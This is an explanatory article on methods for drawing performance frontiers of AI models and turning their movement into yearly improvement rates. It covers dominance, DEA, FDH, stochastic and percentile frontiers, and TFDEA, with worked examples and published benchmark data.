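A simpler way to handle small differences is a fixed tolerance, such as ignoring any deficit of up to two points. This can go wrong when models form a chain:

| Model | Score | Standard tasks per dollar |
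|---|---|---|
| P | 80% | 4 |
| Q | 78.5% | 8 |
| R | 77% | 16 |

Q is within two points of P and costs half as much, so it displaces P. R displaces Q in the same way. If the analyst deletes every displaced model, only R is left, even though R is three points below P and so doesn't displace it. A better procedure deletes a model only if one that stays on the frontier displaces it, which leaves P and R. The margins in the confidence-interval rule need the same precaution.

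Another option is to let X dominate Y if X is at least as good on most dimensions. Database researchers, who call the frontier a skyline, have studied this as k-dominance. *K-Dominant Skyline Join Queries* (2017) defines it as being at least as good on k of the d dimensions and better on at least one. If k is half of d or less, two items can dominate each other. Larger values of k still allow cycles.

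Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, give an example from HELM MMLU, a leaderboard that tests language models on 57 subjects and records their speed and answer length as well as accuracy. On formal logic, three older models had these results:

| Model | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Answer length (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
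| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

Lower is better for time and length. GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. All three models are on the frontier under ordinary dominance, but none are under the majority rule, because each loses to one of the others on two of the three metrics.

Gordienko and colleagues found such cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects. They searched for sets of three measures that produce a cycle, so the result shows how easily cycles arise, not how often they occur in a typical comparison. They also identified conditions that prevent cycles. One is that the models can be put in a single order in which each measure's scores peak at one model and fall with distance from it on either side. This condition held for all 57 subjects in 1,426 of 3,486 combinations of models and measures.

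More models make the problem worse. According to *Threshold phenomena in k-dominant skylines of random samples* (2011), the number of survivors under k-dominance tends towards zero as a random sample grows. An analyst could avoid cycles by averaging each model's ranks, but then a comparison between two models can depend on a third. In 44 of the 57 subjects, Gordienko and colleagues could reverse the order of two existing models by adding another. Dominance doesn't have this problem, because whether X dominates Y depends only on their scores.

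The rules also differ in how easily a developer can exploit them by training a model on the tests. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) assumes that such training puts the model at the top of any chosen test. Suppose a model trails a rival on eight of 12 tests. It needs to catch up on only two of those eight to be at least as good as the rival on half the tests, but it must catch up on all eight to dominate the rival. To join the frontier, it needs only the sole top score on one test.

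### Accuracy and running time

Epoch AI has drawn frontiers on two dimensions, accuracy and the average time a model takes per question. Its data come from tests it ran in 2025 on models released between June 2023 and May 2025. A model run at two levels of reasoning effort counts as two entries. The tests were GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), MATH Level 5 (hard competition problems), and OTIS Mock AIME (a practice version of an American mathematics competition).

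| Test | Entries | On the frontier | Expected if accuracy and speed were unrelated | Increase in time that halves the error rate (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 104 | 12 | 5.2 | 6.0 times (5.3 to 11.3) |
| MATH Level 5 | 90 | 8 | 5.1 | 1.7 times (1.5 to 2.4) |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 43 | 11 | 4.3 | 2.8 times (2.4 to 3.3) |

The expected frontier sizes come from the same sum that gives 5.2 for 100 random models. The actual frontiers are larger, as expected when higher accuracy takes more time.

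To get the last column, Epoch AI fitted a straight line through the frontier entries, with the logarithm of time on one axis and minus the logarithm of the error rate on the other. This amounts to

error rate = c × time^(−b)

so halving the error rate multiplies the time by 2^(1/b). A factor of 6.0 corresponds to b = 0.39. On GPQA Diamond, for instance, Gemini 2.0 Flash got 36% of questions wrong at 6 seconds each and Gemini 2.5 Pro got 16% wrong at 61 seconds. Ten times the time bought slightly more than one halving.

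The lines account for 92% to 97% of the variation, but even random data would give a fairly good fit, because every slower model on a two-dimensional frontier is more accurate by definition. Leaving out OpenAI and Google, which supplied 15 of the 19 models on at least one frontier, was a more informative check. The factors rose to 8.9, 2.5 and 3.0, so the trade-off doesn't depend on those two companies, but its size partly does. The figures compare different models at one time, so they don't give a yearly rate or the effect of letting a single model think longer.

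A model can stay on the frontier because of a single dimension, as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. The November 2023 version scored 28% on GPQA Diamond, where guessing gives 25%, but it took only 1.14 seconds per question and no entry was faster. Epoch AI had set a minimum accuracy of 25%, and a minimum of 30% would have removed the model.

Small leads also matter on GPQA, where four of the 12 entries scored 66% or 67%, with times from 7.6 to 11.5 seconds. One point is about two of the test's 198 questions. With a tolerance of about a point, the fastest of the four, Gemini 2.0 Pro, would dominate the other three. The times are uncertain too, because providers change how fast they serve a model and Epoch AI ran the tests on different days.

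### Single models and systems

Users can send each question to the model most likely to answer it correctly, or collect several answers and choose among them. In *The Capability Frontier*, Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026) estimated how much such combinations could achieve. They ran 21 models ten times each on 16 tests of coding, reasoning, medicine and other subjects, and compared ideal combinations with the best single model on each test.

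| What answers each question | Average accuracy | Average reduction in error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 82.4% | – |
| The model most likely to be right | 88.8% | 54% |
| One answer from every model, with a perfect judge | 91.7% | 66% |
| Ten answers from every model, with a perfect judge | 95.2% | 82% |

A combination that only matched the best model's accuracy cost 85% less on average. These figures are all upper limits, because no real system can identify in advance which model will be right.

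The 54% reduction in errors is an average over tests, and tests near their ceiling have a large influence on it. On one Python test, accuracy rose from 97.4% to 99.5%, an 80% reduction in errors. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which involves work at a computer terminal, accuracy rose from 40.8% to 49.0%, a reduction of only 14%. Calculating the reduction from the average accuracies instead gives 36%.

The 82% figure is harder to accept as a measure of capability. Fowler and colleagues describe it as a gain at matched cost, but they report an average cost of $9.34, about 55 times the $0.17 for the best single model. The figure also assumes a judge that is free and never wrong. On GPQA Diamond, where each question has four options, a perfect judge brings accuracy to 100% with one answer from each model. But 21 random guesses would include the right option 99.8% of the time, so the result is almost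 no evidence of the models' ability. A perfect judge is more realistic for programming tasks with reliable automatic checks.

Comparing systems instead of single models can move the frontier outward but never inward, because a system can always use one model for everything. Single models that were on the frontier may then be dominated by systems that combine several models. A user could run such a system, unlike the hypothetical blends of models in DEA. If its models have different release dates, the system should take the date of the newest one.

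A single model with its harness is also a system, and the harness can matter as much as it did on ARC-AGI-3. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) got about 33% on SWE-bench Verified from Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a simple harness, while the same model reached 62.2% with the best public harness, which is 3.3 times the odds of success.

Repeated runs introduce another error. Imagine 21 models that each have exactly a 50% chance of answering a question correctly. After ten runs each, the best of them will have been right 79% of the time on average, purely by luck. Choosing the best model for each question from its recorded runs, and then reporting that record as its ability, therefore overstates what the combination can do. For normally distributed scores, Fowler and colleagues approximate the excess as

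excess ≈ σ × √(2 ln L / G)

where L is the number of models, G the number of runs and σ the variation between runs. It shrinks as the runs increase and grows with the number of models.

In Fowler and colleagues' data, the uncorrected method overstated accuracy by only 1.2% on average, and by 8.7% at most, because most models either usually solve a given question or usually fail it. It understated the cost of the ideal combination by more, 37.5% on average. They corrected for this partly by extrapolating to an unlimited number of runs, but they had only ten runs, and their simulations suggest that a reliable fit needs about 50. A simpler safeguard is to use half of the runs to choose the model and the other half to score it. This gives the correct 50% in the example with 21 equal models.

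The same luck affects an ordinary frontier, because it is made up of the best scores among many. If all models were equally good, the top score would be about 1.9 standard errors too high on average among 20 models, and about 2.5 among 100. On a test with a standard error of 3 points, testing 100 models instead of 20 would therefore raise the record by almost 2 points, even with no improvement in the models. Rerunning the frontier models and using only the new scores removes most of this effect.

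## Drawing the frontier and measuring distance to it

Dominance determines which models are on the frontier but not how far behind the others are. The usual measure of that distance is the *expansion factor*, the single number by which all of a model's values must be multiplied to reach the frontier. The factor depends on where the frontier runs between the observed models, and the main methods make different assumptions about this.

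### The linear program

DEA finds the factor by linear programming, a technique for maximizing a quantity when all the constraints are weighted sums. In the version that Ray (2014), in *Data Envelopment Analysis*, sets out, the calculation for model 0 is

maximize φ, subject to

λ₁y₁ᵢ + λ₂y₂ᵢ + … + λₙyₙᵢ ≥ φ y₀ᵢ for every output i

λ₁x₁ₖ + λ₂x₂ₖ + … + λₙxₙₖ ≤ x₀ₖ for every input k

λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₙ = 1, with no λ below zero

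The symbols have these meanings:

- n is the number of models available for comparison.
- yⱼᵢ is model j's value on output i, a dimension where more is better, such as task length.
- xⱼₖ is the amount of input k that model j uses, where less is better, such as memory.
- λⱼ is the weight of model j in a blend of models.
- φ is the expansion factor.

The solution is the blend that uses no more of any input than model 0 and offers the largest multiple of all of model 0's outputs. Both dimensions of the five invented models are outputs, so the constraint on inputs does not apply.

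With two outputs, the problem can be solved graphically, with task length on the horizontal axis and standard tasks per dollar on the vertical axis. Multiplying both of a model's values by the same factor moves it outward along a straight line from the origin, and φ is the factor that brings it to the frontier.

In year 2, the frontier runs flat at 12 tasks per dollar to D at (2, 12), slopes down in a straight line to E at (8, 6), and then drops vertically at 8 hours. Along the sloped part, the two values add up to 14. The flat and vertical parts follow from free disposal, the assumption that if a combination is possible, so is any worse one.

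| Model | Starts at | Reaches the frontier at | Expansion factor | Blend used for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 8) | (1.5, 12) | 1.5 | D alone |
| B | (4, 4) | (7, 7) | 1.75 | One sixth D, five sixths E |
| C | (6, 1) | (8, 1.33) | 1.33 | E alone |

B's values add up to 8, so it reaches the sloping part at 14/8 = 1.75. A meets the flat part at 12/8 = 1.5, and C meets the vertical part at 8/6 ≈ 1.33.

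A reaches the frontier half an hour short of D's task length, and C reaches it 4.67 tasks per dollar short of E. The expansion factor leaves out these shortfalls, called slacks, which can be misleading when the factor is 1. Model F, with 8-hour tasks at 5 tasks per dollar, has a factor of 1 because no model handles tasks longer than 8 hours, yet E dominates it. Charnes and colleagues therefore counted a case as efficient only if its factor was 1 and all its slacks were zero.

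Their original calculation, which gives each case the weights that maximize its score, produces the same result as a score of 1/φ. B scores highest when an hour and a task per dollar count equally. D and E then total 14 each and B totals 8, so B's score is 0.57, or 1/1.75. C scores highest when only task length counts, which gives it 6/8, or 1/1.33. C's factor of 1.33 therefore does not reflect E's sixfold lead in tasks per dollar.

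### Comparing with single models only

No model in the example offers 7-hour tasks at 7 tasks per dollar. The *free disposal hull* (FDH) avoids such invented reference points by comparing each model only with models that exist. *Maximum incremental (minimum decremental) ratio and one-sided RTS in FDH production technologies* (Mostafaee and Soleimani-damaneh, 2018) traces the method to Deprins, Simar and Tulkens in 1984. FDH uses the same program with every λ restricted to 0 or 1, as the software guide *Conventional and Fuzzy Data Envelopment Analysis with deaR* (2025) explains.

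This makes the calculation simple enough to do by hand. Divide the values of each available model by those of the model under study, and keep the smallest ratio for each. The largest of these is the expansion factor. For B, the ratios are:

| Compared with | Task length | Tasks per dollar | Smaller ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 2/4 = 0.5 | 12/4 = 3 | 0.5 |
| E | 8/4 = 2 | 6/4 = 1.5 | 1.5 |

Under FDH, B's factor falls from 1.75 to 1.5. The factors for A and C stay the same because DEA already compared each with a single model. The FDH factor is never higher than the DEA factor, since a single model is also a blend with all the weight on one member.

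The two methods can also disagree about which models are on the frontier. Suppose another model, G, completes 4-hour tasks at 8 tasks per dollar. Neither D nor E dominates it, so it is on the FDH frontier. But its values add up to 12, which puts it inside the sloping line, so DEA gives it a factor of 1.17. G is really behind only if a buyer could obtain a blend of D and E.

### When a blend is available to buyers

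A user can blend two models by dividing queries between them. Suppose one model answers 70% of questions correctly at 1 cent each, and another answers 90% correctly at 5 cents each. Choosing between them by coin toss for each question gives an average accuracy of 80% at an average cost of 3 cents. A third model with 78% accuracy at 3 cents is worse than this blend, although neither of the first two models dominates it on its own.

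*RouterBench* (2024), a benchmark for systems that choose a model for each query, calls this kind of random mixture the Zero router. A user can reach any point on the straight line between two models by varying the probabilities. A router that recognizes easy questions should do better than random choice, so the line is a minimum standard for routers.

DEA suits data of this kind. *CP-Agent* (2026), a study of a system for solving programming-contest problems, used it with the average cost per problem as the input and the share solved at the first submission as the output. With DeepSeek-V3.2-Chat as the underlying model, the frontier was made of straight lines joining the model on its own, an older method called Reflexion, and CP-Agent. Both quantities are averages over problems, so a user could reach a point on one of these lines by splitting the problems between the two systems it joins.

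*Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) describes the router designer's problem as minimizing average cost while keeping average quality above a minimum, typically 95% to 99% of the best model's. Because the minimum applies only to the average, a router can meet it and still send a hard question to a model that answers incorrectly.

For task length, the blend has no such practical meaning. A buyer with a 7-hour task cannot give it to D, which manages only 2 hours, and E completes 6 standard tasks per dollar, not the 7 the blend implies. Sending other work to D doesn't make this task cheaper. Seven hours is the average of the two models' limits, and no available model reaches it at that price. The same problem arises when averaging the longest text a model can read or the hardest proof it can find.

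A system that sorts work by length can still do better than any blend on the sloping line. If half the work is short enough for D and E does the rest, the system handles tasks of up to 8 hours and averages 8 standard tasks per dollar. This result depends on the mix of work and on sorting the tasks correctly. A developer might also split a long task into pieces for D, but only a test of the whole system would show whether this works.

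The choice of scale causes a further problem, even for routing. Splitting queries equally between models with accuracies of 50% and 90% gives 70%, or odds of 2.3. If the analyst has recorded accuracy as odds, DEA averages 1 and 9 to get 5, which corresponds to an accuracy of 83%, more than an equal split can achieve. Tasks per dollar have a similar problem. Splitting queries equally between D and E costs 12.5 cents per task, or 8 tasks per dollar, but DEA's average is 9, which would be correct only for a buyer who split the money equally.

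The solution is to calculate the mixtures first, using accuracy and cost per query. The analyst then adds them to the data as extra systems, converts everything to the final scales and applies FDH. This way, the analysis includes only mixtures that a user can obtain.

### Constant and variable returns to scale

Requiring the λs to add up to 1 makes every blend a weighted average. *Some Models for Estimating Technical and Scale Inefficiencies in Data Envelopment Analysis* (Banker, Charnes and Cooper, 1984) introduced this condition, and economists call this version *variable returns to scale*. The original 1978 program omits the condition and assumes that output grows in proportion to input, which is called *constant returns to scale*.

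With one input and one output, constant returns reduce the frontier to the single best ratio of output to input. Suppose the analyst takes the price of a standard task as the input and task length as the only output:

| Model | Price per task (cents) | Task length (hours) | Hours per dollar of task price | Factor, constant returns | Factor, variable returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12.5 | 1 | 8 | 6 | 5 |
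| B | 25 | 4 | 16 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 100 | 6 | 6 | 8 | 1.33 |
| D | 8.3 | 2 | 24 | 2 | 1 |
| E | 16.7 | 8 | 48 | 1 | 1 |

These factors differ from the earlier ones because only task length expands, while price stays fixed. Under constant returns, only E is on the frontier, and D appears to be half as good as it should be. The calculation assumes that someone could buy a version of E that handles 4-hour tasks at half the price, or one that handles 16-hour tasks at double the price, but neither product exists. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) used this form of the program and placed only two of 318 priced models on the frontier.

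Constant returns make sense for amounts of work, since twice the budget buys about twice as many completed tasks, but rarely for ability, as RoBERTa-base's fall from the frontier illustrated. If every model uses the same amount of each input, constant and variable returns give the same expansion factors. An analysis with no inputs, like the one with two outputs above, needs variable returns, because without the condition on their sum, the λs could grow without limit, and so could the expansion factor.

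With variable returns, the program sometimes has no solution. For example, D costs 8.3 cents per task, while A, the cheapest of the three year 0 models, costs 12.5 cents. If D is compared with only those three models, no blend of them costs as little as D, so D has no factor. *Technology Forecasting using Data Envelopment Analysis in Stata* (Lee and Lee, 2019) lists hard-to-solve cases of this version among the method's challenges and gives products with disruptive technology as an example. Such products are often the ones a forecaster most wants to compare. Recording tasks per dollar as an output avoids the problem here, because a blend then has no price limit to meet.

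### Fitted surfaces and stochastic frontiers

An analyst can fit an equation for the frontier instead of joining the best observed models. An ordinary regression runs through the middle of the data, so some models perform better than what should be the maximum. One remedy is to raise the whole fitted surface until no model lies above it. But the model furthest above the original surface then determines how far the whole surface rises, so a single lucky score can shift the frontier even for very different kinds of model.

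*Stochastic frontier analysis*, which economists introduced in 1977, separates luck from real shortfalls. For one output y and inputs x, the equation is

ln y = ln f(x) + v − u

where f(x) is the frontier, v is random error in either direction, and u is the amount by which a case falls short, which is never negative. The method estimates the two parts from the shape of the leftover variation. Random errors are symmetrical, while shortfalls stretch the distribution downward.

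*Data Envelopment Analysis with Alternative Returns to Scale* (Ray, 2018) compares stochastic frontiers with DEA. Stochastic frontiers provide standard errors and allow the usual statistical tests, but they require the analyst to choose a formula for f. If the formula is wrong, its errors can look like inefficiency. DEA needs no formula, but it counts every deviation from the frontier as real inefficiency.

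AI tests have one advantage here, because the number of questions gives a direct estimate of sampling error. An analyst can use this estimate to help set the size of v, instead of inferring it entirely from the shape of the data. Differences between harnesses add error that this estimate doesn't include. With a dozen models, it is also hard to tell a skewed distribution from a symmetrical one.

Another way to get a smooth surface is to prepare the data with FDH and then fit a neural network to it, as Song, Mangla and colleagues (2026) did in *Integrating AI with nonparametric frontier models*. In simulations, this was more accurate than traditional methods, particularly where each extra unit of input brought a larger gain than the last. Straight lines between observed cases fit poorly there because the true frontier curves below them. The simulated data came from a known formula, so the results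 don't show how well the method would work on a few dozen AI models.

### What one lucky score can do

The objection that DEA treats luck as ability is serious, because one model's score can change the factors of others. Suppose E's recorded task length of 8 hours is uncertain, and the true value could be 6 or 10:

| E's true task length | A's factor | B's factor, DEA | B's factor, FDH | C's factor |
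|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 8 hours | 1.5 | 1.75 | 1.5 | 1.33 |
| 10 hours | 1.5 | 1.93 | 1.5 | 1.67 |

C's factor ranges from no gain in task length to a gain of two thirds, depending on one measurement. A's factor doesn't change, because A is compared with D. B's FDH factor is also stable, because it is limited by E's tasks per dollar. But an error in E's price would affect B's factor directly, so FDH doesn't protect against lucky measurements in general.

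One reply to the objection is to resample the questions and solve the program again for each redrawn set, which gives an interval for the factors. This requires the results for individual questions, which developers don't always publish. It also leaves the upward bias in place, because the redrawn scores are centred on the lucky score rather than the true one. Rerunning the leading models on fresh questions corrects this bias but costs more.

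Resampling the models is less useful. A random draw of five from the five invented models, with replacement, omits E 33% of the time. Omitting a frontier model can move the frontier inward, but no draw can move it beyond the original, so the resulting interval extends in only one direction.

When the data are exact, the estimated frontier tends to lie inside the true one, because the best possible combination may not be among the models observed. *Asymptotic distribution of conical-hull estimators of directional edges* (2010) gives a correction for this bias, along with confidence intervals, assuming constant returns. It also shows that, if this assumption is right, the estimate approaches the true frontier faster than under variable returns. But lucky scores push the estimated frontier outward, and the correction would push it out further.

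### Percentile frontiers

Another approach is to estimate a high percentile instead of the maximum. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) does this with about 7,000 model versions and six tests. For each test, it estimates the score that 98% of models trained with a given amount of computing power do not exceed. This score follows an S-shaped curve that never falls as computing power rises.

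They fitted it with a lopsided penalty. For a model whose score differs from the curve by r,

penalty = 0.98 × r if the model is above the curve, and 0.02 × |r| if it is below

A model above the curve adds 49 times as much to the total penalty as one the same distance below it. Minimizing the penalty pulls the curve up towards the best models, leaving about 2% of all models above it.

A frontier drawn through the maximum score can mislead. For example, a model called Benchmaxx-Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct scored 83% on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, and 48% on hard mathematics problems. The next-best scores among models built on the same base were 36% and 8%, so a frontier through the maximum would give the runner-up on BBH an expansion factor of 2.3. Zhang and colleagues did not investigate why the model scored so high, though its name suggests it was tuned to do well on benchmarks. They argue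 that real improvements usually reappear in several independently developed models, while an isolated spike may come from overfitting or leaked questions.

This method has its own drawbacks. With fewer than 50 models, the 98th percentile is practically the maximum. A real breakthrough looks like an outlier until other developers reproduce it, so the frontier moves late. The percentile also depends on which models developers submit, so many weak submissions would lower it even if the best models had not got worse.

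Zhang and colleagues fitted each test separately, so their curves don't directly give a frontier for several dimensions. A simple extension that guards against one lucky score is to take the second-largest FDH ratio instead of the largest. For B, the largest ratio is 1.5, from the comparison with E, and the second-largest is 1, from comparing B with itself. With only five models, using the second-largest ratio removes all the measured progress.

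### Which method suits which data

For the few dozen models in a typical AI comparison, FDH is the safer starting point because it compares each model only with models that exist. DEA is also worth running, since the gap between the two factors shows how much of the result depends on blends of models.

| Data | Suitable method | Main precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Task length or another limit on a single job is a dimension | FDH | Factors can jump when one model enters or leaves |
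| All dimensions are averages over queries, such as accuracy and cost | DEA with variable returns | Calculate blends before converting to odds or tasks per dollar |
| Outputs are amounts of work that grow in step with the budget | DEA with constant returns | Don't include measures of ability |
| A hundred or more noisy scores, one output and a credible formula | Stochastic frontier | Try other formulas |
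| Hundreds of comparable models on one test | High percentile | Check whether the mix of models has changed |
| Fewer than about ten models | FDH, with each leading score varied by its error | Report a range of factors |
| The question is about the typical model, not the best | Regression | Don't describe the result as a frontier |

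## Turning the frontier's movement into a yearly rate

An expansion factor of 1.75 measures how far model B has fallen behind by year 2, but not how fast the frontier moved. A yearly rate also requires a date for the old model and a date for the point on the frontier it is compared with. TFDEA is a procedure for choosing these dates and combining the results for many old products into one rate.

### The procedure

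Lim, Anderson and Inman (2014), in *Choosing Effective Dates From Multiple Optima in Technology Forecasting*, set out the calculation, which has five steps for AI models:

1. Measure each model against the frontier at its release, using only models that were out by then. Keep the models with an expansion factor of 1.
2. Measure the remaining models against the latest frontier. Keep those whose factor φ is now above 1.
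3. Find the *effective date* of each comparison point, the average release date of the models in the blend, weighted by their shares λ.
4. Convert each factor to a yearly rate.
5. Average the rates.

With variable returns to scale, the formulas for steps 3 and 4 are

effective date = λ₁t₁ + λ₂t₂ + … + λₙtₙ

rate = φ^(1 / (effective date − release date))

where tⱼ is the release date of model j. The first step is there because a model that was already behind at its release would have a factor that mixes its own weakness with later progress.

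All five invented models were on the frontier when they came out. D and E are still on it in year 2, so only A, B and C have rates:

| Model | Expansion factor | Comparison point | Effective date | Yearly rate | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | D | 1.00 | 1.50 | 1.7 |
| B | 1.75 | One sixth D, five sixths E | 1.83 | 1.36 | 2.3 |
| C | 1.33 | E | 2.00 | 1.15 | 4.8 |

The mean rate is 1.34, which corresponds to a doubling time of 2.4 years. With FDH, B's factor is 1.5 and its rate is 1.22, which lowers the mean to 1.29.

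Lee and Lee also use the arithmetic mean in the last step. A geometric mean would be more natural because the rates are growth factors, but the two means differ little unless the rates vary widely. In the example, the geometric mean is 1.33.

### Why the rates differ

A's rate is 1.50 and C's is 1.15, so the frontier is changing shape, moving faster at the cheap end than at the long-task end. If it grew by the same factor everywhere, all three rates would be equal. The mean of 1.34 would be too low for a buyer who wants cheap short tasks and too high for one who needs the longest tasks.

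The rates also cover different periods. A's rate describes only the first year, because D came out in year 1 and nothing has beaten it at the cheap end since. Measuring the frontier in the same three directions at the end of each year gives a different picture:

| Direction | Growth in first year | Growth in second year | Average yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's mix of qualities | 1.50 | 1.00 | 1.22 |
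| B's mix | 1.17 | 1.50 | 1.32 |
| C's mix | 1.00 | 1.33 | 1.15 |

Over the two years, the cheap end still moved faster than the long-task end, but the middle moved fastest. All three averages are below TFDEA's mean of 1.34. TFDEA measures A's elapsed time only until D appears, so it excludes the year in which the cheap end did not move.

A table like this is a useful check on any TFDEA result. It can be made even if no model has left the frontier, and it distinguishes changes in how fast the frontier moves from changes in its shape.

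### Rates for parts of the frontier

Lim and Anderson (2014) noticed that a single average rate sometimes made forecasts too conservative or too aggressive. In *Improving forecast accuracy by a segmented rate of change in technology forecasting*, they proposed a separate rate for each segment of the frontier, because different segments can represent different product families.

One way to calculate such rates is to give each model on the current frontier the average rate of the older models compared with it, weighted by its share in each comparison. D is the whole of A's comparison point and one sixth of B's, so its local rate is

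(1 × 1.50 + 1/6 × 1.36) / (1 + 1/6) = 1.48

The same calculation for E, using five sixths of B and all of C, gives 1.25. A forecaster would use a rate near 1.48 for cheap models and near 1.25 for long tasks.

Lim and Anderson tested segment rates on six published applications. They moved the forecasting date forward in steps and each time predicted products that the calculation had not yet used. Segment rates gave more accurate forecasts than a single rate. A weakness is that this approach divides an already small number of rates into smaller groups. In the example, E's rate depends on two old models, one of which also contributes to D's. With so little data, one unusual product can easily make a segment look fast-moving.

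### Rates that change over time

A constant rate is also a strong assumption. Durmuşoğlu and Dereli (2011), in *On the technology forecasting using data envelopment analysis (TFDEA)*, call it the method's fundamental handicap because technologies seldom advance at a steady pace for long. Their alternative, according to Lim and colleagues, uses a cubic regression to let the rate change. Durmuşoğlu and Dereli describe its results for a wireless communication technology as promising.

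Lim and colleagues also cite a version by Shin, developed for graphics processors, that adds a growth curve to reflect how mature each attribute is. *Computer assisted technology intelligence* (2018) describes software that can vary the rate in three ways: regression, a neural network and system dynamics, which simulates feedback between parts of a system.

The trouble with all of these is how little data there is to fit. When Lim and colleagues reanalysed Martino's fighters as of 1960, only six aircraft had usable rates:

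| Aircraft | First flight | Expansion factor by 1960 | Effective date | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-80 | 1944 | 1.68 | 1957.2 | 1.040 |
| F-84 | 1946 | 1.96 | 1958.2 | 1.057 |
| F-86 | 1947 | 1.73 | 1957.3 | 1.055 |
| F-89 | 1949 | 1.20 | 1956.0 | 1.026 |
| F-94 | 1950 | 1.92 | 1955.6 | 1.124 |
| F-100 | 1953 | 1.41 | 1956.2 | 1.114 |

The two most recent aircraft have the highest rates, but this doesn't establish acceleration because the periods overlap. The F-80's rate covers 1944 to 1957, and the F-100's covers three years within that span. A curve fitted to the six rates against first-flight dates would treat these overlapping periods as separate moments. A cubic curve would also require estimating four coefficients from only six rates, and it can bend sharply up or down just beyond the data, in the range used for forecasting. Comparing frontiers at successive dates, as in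 the table for the invented models, is a safer way to look for a changing rate.

### Database systems, the first application

TFDEA's first application was to the computer systems that run business databases. In *Assessing the rate of change in the enterprise database system market*, Anderson, Hollingsworth and Inman (2001) wanted to estimate a yearly rate of improvement from the results of tests published by the Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC), an industry body. They used DEA with variable returns to scale because product life cycles don't necessarily measure changes in performance, and because they shared Alexander and Nelson's objection to extrapolating a single measure.

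Inman and Anderson (2004), in *TFDEA*, illustrate the method with eight systems. The input is the total cost of owning the system, and the output is the number of transactions it handles per minute on a test called TPC-C. They list the costs and speeds but give no yearly rate for these eight. The five steps give the rates in the last two columns:

| System | Year | Total cost | Transactions per minute | Rate, DEA | Rate, FDH |
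|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unisys Aquanta QR/6 | 1997 | $297,392 | 7,407 | 1.56 | 1.40 |
| ALR Revolution 6X6 | 1997 | $463,821 | 13,089 | 1.45 | 1.34 |
| Compaq ProLiant 3000 6/450 | 1998 | $176,042 | 6,290 | 1.66 | 1.28 |
| Unisys Aquanta QR/2V | 1998 | $424,297 | 19,118 | 1.39 | 1.28 |
| Compaq ProLiant 3000 6/600 | 1999 | $160,643 | 8,050 | – | – |
| Compaq ProLiant ML570 | 2000 | $201,717 | 20,207 | – | – |
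| Dell PowerEdge 6450 | 2000 | $334,936 | 31,231 | – | – |
| Unisys e-@ction Enterprise Server | 2000 | $797,935 | 61,390 | – | – |

The mean rate is 1.51 a year with DEA and 1.32 with FDH, or doubling times of about 20 and 30 months. That is a large gap, though many readers would regard the choice between the two methods as a technical detail.

The first Unisys system shows where the gap comes from. DEA compares it with a blend of the ProLiant ML570 and the Dell that would handle 28,124 transactions a minute at the same cost of $297,392. This blend is 3.8 times as fast as the Unisys, but nobody sold such a machine. FDH compares the Unisys with the ML570 alone, which is 2.7 times as fast. This understates the improvement because it does not count the $95,675 that the buyer saves. The rate that mattered to a buyer probably lay between the two.

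The 1999 ProLiant has no rate because it was still the cheapest system in 2000, which kept it on the frontier. The ML570 handled 2.5 times as many transactions for 26% more money, so anyone with a budget slightly above the minimum would have seen rapid progress that doesn't appear in the ProLiant's result.

The cost figures may also cover different periods. TPC's record for the first Unisys system gives a five-year cost of ownership, while TPC's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a total that includes three years of maintenance. If some systems in a series use five years and others use three, part of the apparent improvement comes from the change in accounting.

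Inman and Anderson also checked the method on 1,265 cases from the full data. It predicted the range in 43% of them, and a variant that apparently combines two ways of measuring distance did so in 63%. They concluded that the method estimates future trends well but is vulnerable to disruptive technologies.

### Dating the comparison point

The original form of TFDEA dated every comparison point to the time of the analysis instead of using effective dates. Inman later introduced the weighted average. For the invented models A, B and C, a fixed date of year 2 gives rates of 1.22, 1.32 and 1.15, and lowers the mean from 1.34 to 1.23.

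Suppose no new model comes out in year 3. With a fixed date, the mean falls to 1.15 because the same gains now cover three years, while with effective dates it stays at 1.34 for as long as the standstill lasts. Effective dates suit an analyst who thinks the latest products are just a little old. A fixed date is better for measuring how fast the frontier has moved over the whole period, including any standstills.

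Effective dates can also produce impossible results. The Boeing 777-200ER was on the frontier when it was released in 1997, but by 2007 a blend of other airliners was about 1% better. Most of that blend consisted of older aircraft, so its effective date was 1995.8, more than a year before the 777-200ER came out. The elapsed time was therefore negative, which turned the improvement into an apparent decline, with a yearly rate of 0.992. An earlier study included this figure in its average. Lim and colleagues later left it out. In their data, including it would cut the average yearly gain from 0.20% to 0.11%.

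The invented models can produce the same problem. In year 1, B's factor is 1.17 and its comparison point is one third D and two thirds C, which gives an effective date of 0.33. If B had come out in year 0.5, its rate would be 0.40, as if performance had fallen by 60% in a year. If it had come out in year 0.3, its rate would be about 100.

Averaging the dates causes these results. Dating a blend by its newest member, as with systems that combine several models, avoids negative periods. A model that was on the frontier at its release can fall behind only if something newer appears, so the newest member of its comparison point must be newer than the model. With this rule, B's rate in year 2 is 1.32 and the mean is 1.33. The drawback is that a new model sets the date even if its share of the blend is tiny.

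Sometimes several blends reach the same point on the frontier. Suppose a model H, released in year 1, completes 5-hour tasks at 9 standard tasks per dollar. H lies on the line between D and E, so B's comparison point could be one sixth D and five sixths E, or one third H and two thirds E. Both blends give a factor of 1.75, but the blend with D has an effective date of 1.83 and gives B a rate of 1.40, while the blend with H has an effective date of 1.67 and gives B a rate of 1.36.

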